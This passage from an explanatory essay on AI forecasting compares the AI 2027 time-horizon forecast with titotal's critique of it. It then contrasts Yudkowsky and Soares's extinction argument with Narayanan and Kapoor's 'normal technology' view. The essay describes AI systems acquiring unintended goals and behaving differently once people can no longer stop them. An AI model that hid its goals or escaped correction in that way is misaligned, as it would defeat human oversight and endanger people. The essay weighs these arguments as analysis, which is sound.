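| Time since the start | Growth with steady doubling | Growth when each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 40 times | 150 times |
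| 3 years | 256 times | about 40,000 times |

After one year the curves are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, but after three years they imply very different outcomes.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. He argued that it offered little evidence for this particular curve, and that the curve fitted the earlier history of time horizons badly when he ran it backwards. He also showed that the starting point hardly affected the predicted date. To reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the accelerating curve takes about 31 months from a starting horizon of one hour and about 41 months from one second. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds only ten months, whereas with steady doubling it would add more than four years.

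Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that if AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, their time horizon becomes infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thought that a system able to do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one, so later doublings should come more easily than early ones.

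The first of these arguments shows that an exponential must fail at some point if such systems ever exist, but not when. The curve could stay exponential until horizons reach several years and still be consistent with the argument. The second proposes a mechanism, which researchers could test by comparing the mistakes systems make on tasks of different lengths. Titotal also thought people should not base major decisions on forecasts this fragile. Lifland answered that people have to plan somehow, and that an explicit model is better than an unstated one.

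In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the story placed two years after publication would happen after about three years. In an update that April, they and a colleague put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

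They deserve credit for making predictions that anyone could check and for reporting that progress had been slower than predicted. But they graded themselves, and the first year provides the least evidence about acceleration, because a forecaster who expected steady doubling could have earned a similar grade.

### Two views of AI catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI system much better than people at nearly every mental task, will pursue goals that nobody intended and kill everyone in the process if it is built with anything like present methods. Nielsen compares this to the way people have wiped out other species, without malice, because it was convenient.

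Yudkowsky and Soares's main structural assumption is that a system's behavior while people can still stop it is a poor guide to its behavior once they can't. Developers can test a system as often as they like before that point, but they can't correct a mistake after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but not repair in flight. Applied to the bridge example, their view is that the 20-tonne lorry is the first load that matters, and that nobody will be left to repair the bridge if it collapses.

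The best support for this assumption comes from how developers make AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, without writing down its goals, and many different internal goals could produce that behavior. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI showed the same difficulty on a small scale. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked sweet food because it supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

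The example of evolution supports the claim that good behavior in tests doesn't guarantee good behavior later. It doesn't establish that nearly all the goals a system might acquire would be fatal to people, which the claim in the book's title requires. Evolution is also a single case, and it could not inspect the creatures it produced or correct them partway through.

It would count against Yudkowsky and Soares if researchers could examine an AI system and correctly predict how a much stronger successor would behave when it believed nobody could stop it, and could do this for several generations in a row. They could still reply that the last step, to a system that really can't be stopped, is different from all the earlier ones. But if they rejected every result from weaker systems for this reason, they also couldn't use the bad behavior of weaker systems as evidence for their own view.

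Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took a very different view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to change how they work, and they think the last step determines how fast the change happens.

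Their main structural assumption is that powerful AI will reach important uses gradually, through organizations that keep control of it. If so, mistakes will show up while they are still small enough to correct. This is like raising the load on the bridge a tonne at a time and inspecting the girders after each crossing.

Their best support comes from history. Factories had electric motors for decades before gaining much from them, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around the new power source. Adoption is often slower still where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it. Regulators and buyers have good reasons to be slow after failures like that.

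These examples come from technologies that could not improve themselves, copy themselves or act on their own. To use them as a reference class for advanced AI, Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that these differences don't matter much, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Also, loading a bridge gradually doesn't protect it if a bad weld gives no warning before it fails.

Their view would lose support if organizations regularly handed important decisions to AI systems within months of the systems becoming able to make them, with little human checking. It would lose even more if AI systems greatly sped up AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy, because slow adoption elsewhere would no longer limit how capable the systems became. A serious accident with no smaller warnings beforehand would count against the idea that mistakes show up early.

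Shared evidence has not brought the two views together because each pair can explain the evidence the other favors. Yudkowsky and Soares see decades of slow adoption as evidence about tools that could not resist correction. When a system misbehaves in a laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor take that as a reason to keep it away from important decisions, which they think organizations can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team on many points. In November 2025, members of both groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that people should not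 let such systems control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. They wanted AI companies to be more open and governments to be better able to follow what those companies are doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not sign that statement, and they want a much stronger measure, an international ban on building superintelligence. The two groups who signed it still disagree about how soon strong AGI might come and how quickly it would take effect. But they could agree on several precautions because the case for each one holds under both models.
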